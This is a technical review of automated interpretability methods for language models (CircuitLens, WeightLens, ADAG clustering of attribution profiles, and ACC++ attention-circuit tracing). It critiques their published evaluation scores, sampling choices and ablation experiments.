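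$$\text{steering faithfulness}=\frac{\max\bigl(\max_m R_m-R_0,\;0\bigr)}{1-R_0}$$

$R_m$ is the share of continuations that express the concept at multiplier $m$, and $R_0$ is the share when the feature is set to zero. If the concept appears in 2 of 50 continuations at zero and in 5 of 50 at the best multiplier, the score is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.06. A score of 1 would mean some multiplier puts the concept in every continuation. Because this test is resource-intensive, Puri and colleagues run it only for features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness.

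### CircuitLens against two baselines

One baseline uses the descriptions already on Neuronpedia. Nobody has documented exactly how the site produced them, but Boggust and colleagues describe one of its methods, which gives the explainer a feature's top five texts with an activation value beside each token. The other baseline is MaxAct*, the method from the colour example, which also comes from Puri and colleagues.

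Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran CircuitLens in two ways. One used the sample of 24 million tokens and drew texts from the full range of activations, as described earlier. The other used the dataset behind MaxAct*, which has 2.3 billion tokens, and drew only from the strongest activations. These are the average scores in four layers for CircuitLens-Full, the version that also shows the explainer the output words a feature helped produce:

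| Score | Method | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | MaxAct* | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| | CircuitLens, small dataset | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| | CircuitLens, large dataset | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Responsiveness | MaxAct* | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | CircuitLens, small dataset | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| | CircuitLens, large dataset | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
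| Purity | MaxAct* | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| | CircuitLens, small dataset | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| | CircuitLens, large dataset | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Averaged over the ten layers tested, CircuitLens on the large dataset scores 0.62 for clarity, against 0.43 for MaxAct*. It also leads by 0.07 on responsiveness but by only 0.02 on purity, and its purity score is lower than that of MaxAct* in layers 21, 23 and 25. On the small dataset, it matches MaxAct* on clarity but does much worse on the other two scores. Neuronpedia averages slightly below MaxAct* on all three.

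The clarity gain on the large dataset is probably not noise. The paper reports no margins of error, but a related experiment in it used about 250 features per layer. With that many features and a typical standard deviation of 0.35, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. The clarity gains of 0.33 in layer 0 and 0.10 in layer 12 are well above that, but the differences in purity in layers 12 and 21 are not.

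The descriptions of layer 12 features are still poor. By the approximation above, texts written from a CircuitLens description activate the feature only about a quarter of the time, compared with a sixth for MaxAct*.

### Did the circuits help?

The CircuitLens descriptions improved clarity the most in layer 0, where features average about one cluster each, so clustering can hardly have helped. Masking probably helped by removing the rest of the sentence when a feature responds to a single token, which makes the token easier for the explainer to name. That is useful, but it doesn't involve finding a cause elsewhere in the text. The gain was much smaller in layer 12, where most features depend heavily on context and tracing should matter most.

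A direct test would compare four versions: masked and clustered, masked only, clustered only, and neither. Golimblevskaia and colleagues didn't test masking or clustering alone. They isolated only the effect of the output words, by also testing a version without them, called CircuitLens-Input. On the large dataset, adding output words raised average clarity from 0.60 to 0.62, so nearly all the gain over MaxAct* must come from something else, such as masking, clustering or the instructions to the explainer.

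The prompts give different instructions, which could matter a lot. The MaxAct* prompt published with FADE instructs the explainer to concentrate on the active tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless necessary, which makes a description like "belt" more likely. The CircuitLens prompt puts literal patterns first and forbids vague phrases such as "in various contexts". It would be easy to run MaxAct* with instructions closer to those of CircuitLens.

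Boggust and colleagues provide some evidence that wording alone can affect clarity. They asked an explainer for structured patterns, such as a political title followed by a surname, instead of ordinary sentences. Without any circuit tracing, these patterns scored higher on clarity than Neuronpedia-style descriptions for all three sets of SAE features they tested. However, their explainer also saw ten texts instead of five, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

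CircuitLens uses 100 texts per feature and MaxAct* uses 15, but this probably explains little of any difference in their results. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of texts for SAE features from 15 to 50, clarity rose only from 0.57 to 0.60.

### Strong activations and the full range

Sampling only the strongest activations produced higher clarity, responsiveness and purity in every layer than sampling the full range, although Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that the full range represents a feature more accurately. They changed the dataset and the sampling method together, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered. The larger dataset has almost a hundred times as much text, so it contains many more clear examples of a rare feature.

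FADE also favours descriptions of strong activations. Of the 500 sentences the judge rates for each feature, 50 are among those that activate it most strongly. The other 450 come in equal numbers from four bands of sentences ranked by activation: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top twentieth. An average layer 12 feature is active in about 1% of sentences, so only about 20 of those 450 would activate it. The test would therefore include more than twice as many of the strongest activations as other activations, although the strongest are a tiny minority in real text.

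A description therefore gets little credit for covering weaker activations. It may even lose points if it uses its limited words on meanings that the strongest texts don't share. This could partly explain the low purity of CircuitLens on the small dataset in layer 0 (0.30, against 0.60 for MaxAct*).

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate others. Individual neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range. An evaluation that relies on strong activations can therefore miss the multiple meanings that clustering is supposed to reveal.

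The paper doesn't test full-range sampling on the large dataset, perhaps because of the storage required. Saving the activations for 24 million tokens takes about 12 gigabytes per layer, so 2.3 billion tokens would need more than a terabyte per layer. Top-only sampling on the small dataset would need less storage and would also separate the effect of the sampling method from the effect of dataset size.

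### Why the steering scores are near zero

Steering faithfulness is between 0.02 and 0.07 for every method in every layer of this comparison, or roughly one to three extra continuations out of 50 that express the concept. Some of this may be chance, because the formula takes the best of several multipliers. If the concept appeared in 2% of continuations regardless of the feature, and the continuations varied independently, the score would still average about 0.03. We therefore can't tell from these results which method best describes what features do to the output.

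Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to the transcoders. A residual-stream SAE describes everything in the stream at one point, whereas a transcoder feature writes only part of one MLP layer's contribution. The redundancy mentioned for L21F91 weakens the feature's effect further.

Puri and colleagues' earlier results fit this explanation. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, SAE features on the residual stream scored between 0.13 and 0.21 with ordinary descriptions, while MLP neurons scored about 0.01. But to steer an SAE feature, FADE sets it to a multiple of its highest activation anywhere in the data, while for a neuron it multiplies the activation on the current text. A neuron whose activation is near zero therefore stays near zero even when multiplied by 50. This difference could explain part of the gap in scores.

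Redundancy would explain why removing a feature changes little, since other features would do the same job. It is less obvious why adding up to 50 times a feature's highest activation should also have so little effect, and the score depends on finding a multiplier that makes the concept more common.

Another possibility is that the descriptions name what activates a feature rather than what it produces. This does affect SAE features, since describing them by the vocabulary items they promote raised steering faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29. But CircuitLens-Full includes output words and scores no better than CircuitLens-Input, so this is unlikely to be the main problem for transcoders.

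Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits instead. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B switched answers to a chosen country in 93% of cases and to a chosen kind of fact, such as its currency, in 97%. The same approach did much worse at changing which transformation a model applied to a verb, so grouping features doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

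The explanation about transcoders still needs a more controlled test. Researchers could add equal amounts of an SAE feature and a transcoder feature to the residual stream in separate runs, choosing two features from the same layer with nearly the same decoder vector. The outputs should be similar, since the model receives almost the same change. If they were, the low scores would come more from which directions transcoders learn, or how strongly FADE steers them, than from transcoders as such.

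### Adding descriptions from the weights

WeightLens is designed to describe a feature without a dataset or an explainer. It finds vocabulary items and earlier features that have unusually strong fixed connections to the target feature. The candidate words are these vocabulary items and the words in the earlier features' descriptions. WeightLens then runs each candidate through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the target.

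L20F8684, which fires on forms of "all", shows why both steps are necessary. The vocabulary items with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it, so the single-token check removes them. The right words come from an earlier feature, L18F8684, which has a very strong connection to L20F8684 and whose strongest vocabulary items include "All", "all" and "ALL".

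The check can also discard good candidates. L3F9607 fires on Python code that draws plots. The candidates "plots" and "plotted" come from an earlier feature, but WeightLens discards them because neither word activates L3F9607 without its context. It keeps "receptor" because that word does, even though it doesn't describe the plotting code.

This limits how many features the method can describe. It found a validated description for 32.7% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 58.8% in GPT-2 small and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the paper's own evaluation, the plain version of WeightLens had higher clarity than both baselines but lower purity than MaxAct* in all ten Gemma layers tested. A list of valid trigger words makes it easy to write activating texts but can leave out many other contexts that activate the feature.

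Adding these words to CircuitLens on the small dataset raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.51. Responsiveness rose from 0.52 to 0.58 and purity from 0.45 to 0.49, both still well below MaxAct*. Golimblevskaia and colleagues didn't report the combination on the large dataset.

Most of the clarity gain came from layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, where it averaged 0.13, compared with 0.04 in the other six. This may be because the two groups of layers were tested on different kinds of features. In those four layers, the baselines have nearly the same scores in the WeightLens and CircuitLens evaluations. In the other six, the baselines' clarity is lower in the CircuitLens evaluation, by up to 0.18. The researchers seem to have tested CircuitLens only on features WeightLens can describe in the first group, and on a broader sample in the second.

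On the large dataset, CircuitLens reaches a clarity of 0.79 in layer 15 and only 0.27 in layer 12, but layer 15 may have had an easier set of features, so comparing the layers is risky. Comparisons between methods within a layer should still be fair. CircuitLens on the large dataset beats MaxAct* on clarity in both groups of layers.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o-mini writes the CircuitLens descriptions and, by default, also evaluates them. Puri and colleagues compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to a description and 79% of those it rated as a clear match, but only 45% of those it rated as a partial match. It therefore makes sense that FADE discards partial matches. Agreement between two OpenAI models is still weaker evidence than agreement with people.

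Clarity depends less on the judge's opinion than responsiveness and purity do. The judge writes texts from the description, but the model being studied determines whether they activate the feature. The clarity gain is therefore the most credible result here, though it doesn't show that a human reader would understand the feature better.

### Cost and independent checks

CircuitLens is practical for a selection of features but takes a lot of compute for a whole model. Recording activations for the small dataset takes about 5 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A100 and only has to happen once. The rest of the compute grows with the number of features.

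Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 16,384 transcoder features each. At the rates given earlier, analysing all the inputs would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, or 8,500 with 15 output tokens. The best-scoring version also needs the strongest examples from 2.3 billion tokens. If recording time is proportional to the amount of text, finding them would take about 480 GPU-hours for all layers. That adds little for someone analysing every feature, but a lot for someone interested in only a thousand.

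*Circuit Insights* passed peer review and appeared as a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. No outside group seems to have replicated it. Sawant and Krejčí cover the methods in their survey, but they aimed to map the field and did not assess the quality of individual studies. FADE, MaxAct* and CircuitLens all come from the same institute, and Golimblevskaia and Jain worked on all three. An outside group could start by running MaxAct* with the CircuitLens prompt, which requires no circuit tracing and would show how much of the clarity gain comes from the prompt.

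## Grouping features by where their activation comes from and what it affects

CircuitLens sorts the texts that activate one feature, not the features themselves. A single prompt can activate many features that do nearly the same job, and an attribution graph is much easier to read if these share a node. Researchers used to group such features by hand, but *ADAG* ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs"; Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the work.

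### Supernodes made by hand

Ameisen and colleagues prune the parts of their graphs that have little influence on the output, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they also merge related features into supernodes. For example, their model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts and capitalisations. The researchers treated these features as one because all three fed the same later nodes and only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

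They had no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes, and they call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that fired in similar contexts, promoted similar words or had similar connections. They generally wanted the members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

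It is also slow. In the *circuit-tracer* software (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), users pin the nodes that look important, read the top texts for each one, and then group and label them. Annotating a whole graph can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

Supernodes made for one prompt may not carry over to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a supernode for saying "during" would have different members on different prompts. ADAG partly avoids this problem by grouping features over a set of related prompts.

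### Attribution profiles

ADAG first traces a circuit for each prompt. The circuit's features are MLP neurons, a choice the same four researchers defended in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The tracing starts from the sum of the model's five highest logits. ADAG scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the derivative of that sum with respect to the activation, and keeps the neurons that score above 0.5% of the sum.

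It then computes an attribution profile for each remaining neuron. The profile consists of two lists, the input attribution and the output contribution:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$, and $y_j$ is the logit of candidate next token $j$. The input attribution measures how much of the activation came from each prompt token, and the output contribution measures how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate's logit.

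Profiles hold attention weights fixed, as the CircuitLens scores do, so they do not show why a head attended to "Dallas". The CircuitLens scores cover only one step, but a profile's input attribution goes back to the original tokens. In the citation example, it could attribute some of the activation to the surname and not just the comma.

A profile leaves out the route between the input and the neuron. If two neurons received information from "Dallas" through different heads, their contributor sets in CircuitLens would differ, but their profiles could be identical. ADAG therefore groups neurons with similar sources and effects, even if different mechanisms activate them. This is reasonable for simplifying a graph, because the links between supernodes still show part of the route.

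Arora and colleagues also used profiles to measure how far back in the text the causes of a neuron's activation lie. They picked 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. The preceding eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. An explainer given five tokens on either side will therefore often miss the cause, as in the violin example.

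A neuron can also affect predictions made at later tokens. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one the model predicted from.

These figures exclude the token that marks the start of every text. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that token, probably because many heads attend to it by default. Excluding it makes sense because it carries no information about a prompt's content, but the profile of a neuron in a later layer then covers only a small part of its activation.

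### Measuring how alike two neurons are

ADAG compares profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. For neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $p_c$ be the cosine of their input attributions and $q_c$ the cosine of their output contributions, with negative values replaced by zero. The similarity of the two neurons is

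$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c+q_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $p_c$ and $q_c$, which is high only if both are high. Neurons that never occur together get a similarity of zero.

Here are three invented neurons on the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

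| Neuron | Input attribution (capital, state, Dallas) | Output contribution (Austin, Texas, Dallas) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | (2.0, 1.0, 0.2) |
| B | (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) | (1.5, 1.0, 0.5) |
| C | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | (−1.0, −1.5, −0.2) |

Features A and B have an input cosine of 0.99 and an output cosine of 0.98, so their similarity, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.98. A and C also have an input cosine of 0.99, but their output cosine is −0.87. ADAG replaces this negative value with zero, which makes their similarity zero.

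An ordinary average would also give A and C a low score, 0.06. The choice of average matters more when their outputs are less opposed. If the output cosine were −0.2, the ordinary average would be about 0.40, high enough that A and C might share a cluster, but the harmonic mean would still be zero.

Putting A and C in one cluster would understate their importance. Neuron A adds 2.0 to the logit for "Austin" and C subtracts 1.0, so switching off both would lower the logit by about 1.0, half the effect of switching off A alone.

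Averaging similarity over only the prompts that two neurons share can give a high score to neurons that differ greatly in generality. Suppose one neuron is active only for Texas and another is active for all 50 states. If their profiles match on the one prompt they share, their similarity is close to 1. Multiplying the score by the fraction of prompts they share would distinguish them. The Jaccard measure in CircuitLens has a similar effect, because items that appear in only one of the two sets lower the score.

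### Spectral clustering

The similarities form a network in which each neuron is a point and each pair has a link of strength $S_{ij}$. Spectral clustering looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them:

1. Add up the strengths of each neuron's links. Divide every link by the square root of the product of the totals at its two ends, so that well-connected neurons do not dominate.
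2. Find $k$ lists of numbers, with one number per neuron, that change as little as possible across strong links. The lists must be at right angles to one another, so they cannot all be the same.
3. Use each neuron's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, and group the neurons by running k-means on them.

The lists are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the totals from the first step.

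Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, neurons 3 and 4 also have 0.9, and all other pairs have 0.05. If we leave out each neuron's similarity to itself, every total is 1.0, so the first step changes nothing. For $k=2$, the lists are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), up to an overall scale. Neurons 1 and 2 then have the coordinates (1, 1) and neurons 3 and 4 have (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two pairs.

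Two neurons with a similarity of zero can still share a cluster if other neurons link them. The harmonic mean therefore makes neurons with opposite effects less likely to share a cluster, but does not rule this out.

### Balanced clusters matter most

Arora and colleagues compared several methods on a set of questions about US state capitals. These are some of the results for 64 clusters:

| Method | Unevenness of cluster sizes | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
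|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary average, negative results set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without the first step of spectral clustering | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. An opposing pair is two neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token. The silhouette score compares a neuron's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1.

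ADAG has almost no opposing pairs, but the harmonic mean explains only a little of this. Replacing it with an ordinary average raises the rate of such pairs to just 0.5%, while keeping it and skipping the first step of spectral clustering raises the rate to 11.7%, which is worse than k-means.

The cluster sizes explain this better. An unevenness of 4.16 would result if one cluster held about 53% of the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. Nearly all the pairs counted would then come from the big cluster, which would be bound to contain many neurons with opposite effects because it held half the circuit. Much of ADAG's advantage over k-means therefore seems to come from keeping the clusters balanced.

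The silhouette score of 0.19 is low. A typical neuron is only about a fifth closer to the other members of its cluster than to the members of the nearest other cluster. With 16 clusters, the score is just 0.07. Many neurons probably lie near a boundary and could change clusters if the settings changed slightly.

One of those settings is the number of clusters, which the researchers chose by hand, using 64 for state capitals and 256 for addition. For capitals, 64 is a natural choice because it leaves room for the 50 states and some more general roles, and more than half of the resulting clusters concern particular states or their cities. On an unfamiliar task, nobody would know roughly how many roles to expect. Repeating the clustering with, say, 50 and 80 clusters would at least show which groups don't depend on that number.

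### Descriptions by people and by models

To describe a cluster, ADAG averages the profiles of its neurons. One explainer model receives prompts in which the input tokens most responsible for the cluster's activation are highlighted. The rest of each prompt stays visible, whereas CircuitLens would mask it. Another explainer model receives the candidate next tokens with their contribution scores.

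Each explainer writes several descriptions. Another model then predicts the scores from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true scores. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the input and output descriptions into a short label.

Arora and colleagues tested this on eight supernodes they had made by hand for the Dallas question. An expert also wrote descriptions, using the same evidence as the models. The average correlations for inputs were almost equal, at 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the models. For outputs, the models did much better, averaging 0.812 compared with the expert's 0.648.

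The comparison favours the models, because ADAG picked the best of 20 descriptions for each supernode using the same score it then reported. Increasing the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the input scores substantially, so a single attempt would probably have done worse than the expert on inputs. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may simply be good at understanding its own phrasing.

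The descriptions of ADAG's own clusters are uneven. The input description of the Dallas cluster lists "hard drinks" and "visited" along with Dallas. The paper labels cluster 36 "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another, although a cluster for one state and a cluster for states in general would play very different roles in a circuit.

### The state-capitals circuit

The Dallas question takes the two steps described earlier, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on the whole set of capitals questions and then ablated one cluster at a time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by setting its neurons to zero. These are the most informative results for Dallas:

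| Cluster ablated | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

The changes fit the labels. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, the model's prediction is much less specific to Texas, and some probability goes to other southern places. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model outputs the name of the state instead of the capital. The "not" in the last label means that the cluster suppresses southern capitals, so removing that cluster makes "Austin" slightly more likely. Ablating most other clusters changes very little.

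"Austin" is still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so some information about the state must reach the output by another route. The results for other states vary. On a question about California, ablating the "Los Angeles California" cluster left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89.1%. Results for the second step are more consistent. Ablating "capital city first token" made the model name the state on all three questions for which the paper gives full results.

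Clusters can help to explain a mistake, as in the third of these questions, about a city in Georgia. When an ablation had little effect, the model gave "Georgia" a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%, so it seems to get this question wrong by default. Ablating a cluster labelled "state name bias" raised "Atlanta" to 43.6% and made it the top answer.

In Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, ablating one cluster for Austin and Dallas reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. Ablating another, labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", reduced it to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues treat this second cluster as a broad one for capitals, so its label is far too narrow. They also report that, in a separate study of medical advice, scaling some clusters in Llama changed how often it gave harmful answers.

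These interventions are better evidence than the descriptions, and CircuitLens has nothing comparable for its clusters. Ablating random groups of neurons of the same size from the same circuit would be a useful addition, because a large cluster tends to change the output more than a small one, whether or not its members belong together.

### An easy test and a harder one

The Texas features in the Dallas circuit can be found without attribution profiles. Patel and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of the features in each graph and asked it to group them by meaning. On 100 similar questions about states and countries, the model produced a supernode for the right state or country 97 times. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another automatic method that also did well on two capitals circuits. Texas, Dallas and Austin are easy to recognise by name,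 so this task is a weak test of whether grouping by circuit is useful.

Addition is a more informative example, and it shows that a group of features can be coherent without revealing how the model works. Models seem to add by combining many rough rules, such as one for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems, most supernodes were about particular digits or symbols, and only 12 of 1,885 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. The groups still scored well for interpretability. Given a group's description and ten features, a model could pick the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

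ADAG found more of the arithmetic. Arora and colleagues ran it on 10,000 addition problems and examined the circuit for 18 + 24 closely. One cluster was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when the sum was even. This is probably the best sign that attribution profiles capture structure that descriptions of features miss. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different language models and different kinds of feature, and ADAG was run on about fifty times as many problems.

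However, neither ablating nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's top answer to 18 + 24. This is expected if many rules support the same answer, but it also means the experiment doesn't confirm what each cluster does. Shabalin and Piotrowski ablated a larger group of features involved in addition, most of them close to single neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Ablating several of ADAG's clusters together might have a similar effect.

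ADAG is at least fast enough for this kind of work. Tracing all 10,000 addition circuits took about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per problem.

### Neurons or transcoder features

ADAG groups neurons, but its method works with any kind of feature. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders matched the original model substantially better than neurons with weak activations set to zero, and were also substantially more interpretable.

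Arora and colleagues challenged this view in their earlier paper. They measured circuit faithfulness, which is how much of a model's behaviour remains when everything outside a circuit is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{b(\text{circuit})-b(\text{nothing})}{b(\text{full model})-b(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $b$ measures the behaviour, for example by how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. If this preference is 4.0 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.95. Ablating a neuron here means setting it to its average value.

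They argued that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, because each entry mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better attribution method then closed the remaining gap with SAE features. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

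Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the original model, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error that could hide part of a circuit.

The two options also overlap, because many transcoder features in late layers are the near-copies of neurons mentioned earlier. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers, the share was at most a third.

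They also tested how well the transcoder reproduces the way one layer's output in Gemma 3 4B responds to small changes in its input. The match was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. It was the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features. So the features that don't copy neurons appear to explain little about how that layer computes its output.

Transcoders still represent specific two-word phrases better than neurons do. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases, the feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never was. Transcoders can also separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. On a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, while the transcoder had features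 specific to red, each of which combined two to four neurons.

Polysemanticity is less of a problem for ADAG than for pipelines that describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most. If a neuron responds to both Texas and cooking, its profiles on questions about capitals will reflect only the first role. But ADAG puts each neuron in one cluster across all prompts, so a neuron with two roles within the task can still make a cluster less coherent. That may be why one cluster is labelled "Nebraska Kentucky", or the reason may be that 64 clusters were too few.

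For a direct comparison, Patel and colleagues applied their method to neuron graphs built with ADAG's code. It placed 21.6% of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features, and they suggest that many neurons do not stand for a clear concept. The gap is partly due to their keeping about 148 neurons per graph but only about 45 transcoder features, so the neuron graphs included more nodes of minor importance. The method grouped slightly more neurons than transcoder features per graph, 32 compared with 27.

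A question about Burlington is more telling, because the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. Even this difference may be due to the neuron descriptions, which were based on each neuron's strongest activations on general text. If a neuron carries information about Vermont only at moderate activations, its description would not mention the state, but its attribution profile on the question could still show the connection. Running ADAG's clustering on both neurons and transcoder features for the same questions would help settle this, especially if researchers then ablated the Vermont cluster in each.

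## Whether prompts in different circuit clusters use different mechanisms

Researchers also cluster the prompts of a single task by their circuits, usually assuming that the model uses different mechanisms to answer prompts in different clusters. CircuitLens makes a similar assumption about the texts that activate one feature. The assumption is easier to test for prompts because each has a right answer, so one can check whether the circuit from one cluster still produces the right answers in another. Two papers from 2026 cluster prompts this way, and one of them runs this check.

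### Tracing why a head attends

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) study the indirect-object task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. In this task, a model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". Their method, ACC++, improves on one that Franco and Crovella published in 2025. ACC++ addresses why a head attended to a particular token, a question that attribution with frozen attention leaves open.

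A head's raw score for an earlier token $s$, seen from the current token $t$, depends on the matrix $W_{QK}$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into pairs of directions:

$$r[t]^{\top}W_{QK}\,r[s]=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(r[t]\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot r[s])$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the two directions in pair $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. The head gives a high score when the stream at $t$ contains a lot of some $u_k$ and the stream at $s$ contains a lot of the matching $v_k$. ACC++ works out which earlier components put them there:

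1. Split the residual stream at $t$ into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions $u_k$. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. Estimate how much each candidate raised the head's attention weight on $s$. Attention weights add up to 1, so a candidate that raises the raw scores of all tokens equally gets no credit.
3. Remove the candidates one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that made the head attend to $s$.
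4. Do the same for the $v_k$ side, then repeat the whole procedure for every head that sent a signal.

For this task, the threshold is 2.5 times an even share of attention. The final "to" in the example can attend to 14 tokens, so an even share is 0.07 and the threshold is 0.18. If a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.60, removing one signal might lower it to 0.35, and removing a second might lower it to 0.12. ACC++ would then stop and record both signals as links in the circuit. Because it removes signals cumulatively, it can find two signals that are each enough to keep the weight above the threshold. Token ablation, which replaces one word at a time, would miss both.

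ACC++ needs one run of the original model and no transcoders. It also handles rotary position embeddings, which Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions did not yet cover. However, it does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, so its circuits mostly describe attention.

### Clusters by name order, wording and language

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer is the first name in the ABBA order ("Mary and John... John gave") and the second in the BABA order ("John and Mary... John gave").

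They represent each circuit as a set of links, each labelled with the direction it uses, and compare the sets by Jaccard distance, as CircuitLens does for contributor sets. They then use average-linkage clustering, which starts with each prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, stopping at a cutoff distance the researchers choose. This method is less prone to chaining than DBSCAN. With a cutoff of 0.7, it would not join all four texts in the earlier chaining example, because the average distance between the first two texts and the last two is 0.84.

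GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster. In a model of similar size, Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the prompts' wording. Gemma 2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. The links do not record token positions, so the GPT-2 split is not simply a result of the names swapping places in the list of entries. CircuitLens would be more vulnerable to that problem because it records distances.

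To find out what separates the two GPT-2 clusters, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each. Both include head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the end of the sentence, but the signals that reach this head at the final "to" have a negative cosine similarity. The typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as indicating the second item in a parallel pair. This description is plausible because the texts that best match the signal include code with x and y coordinates and phrases like "IRS-1 and IRS-2". In the ABBA prompt, the correct name is the first of the pair, and the head receives more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

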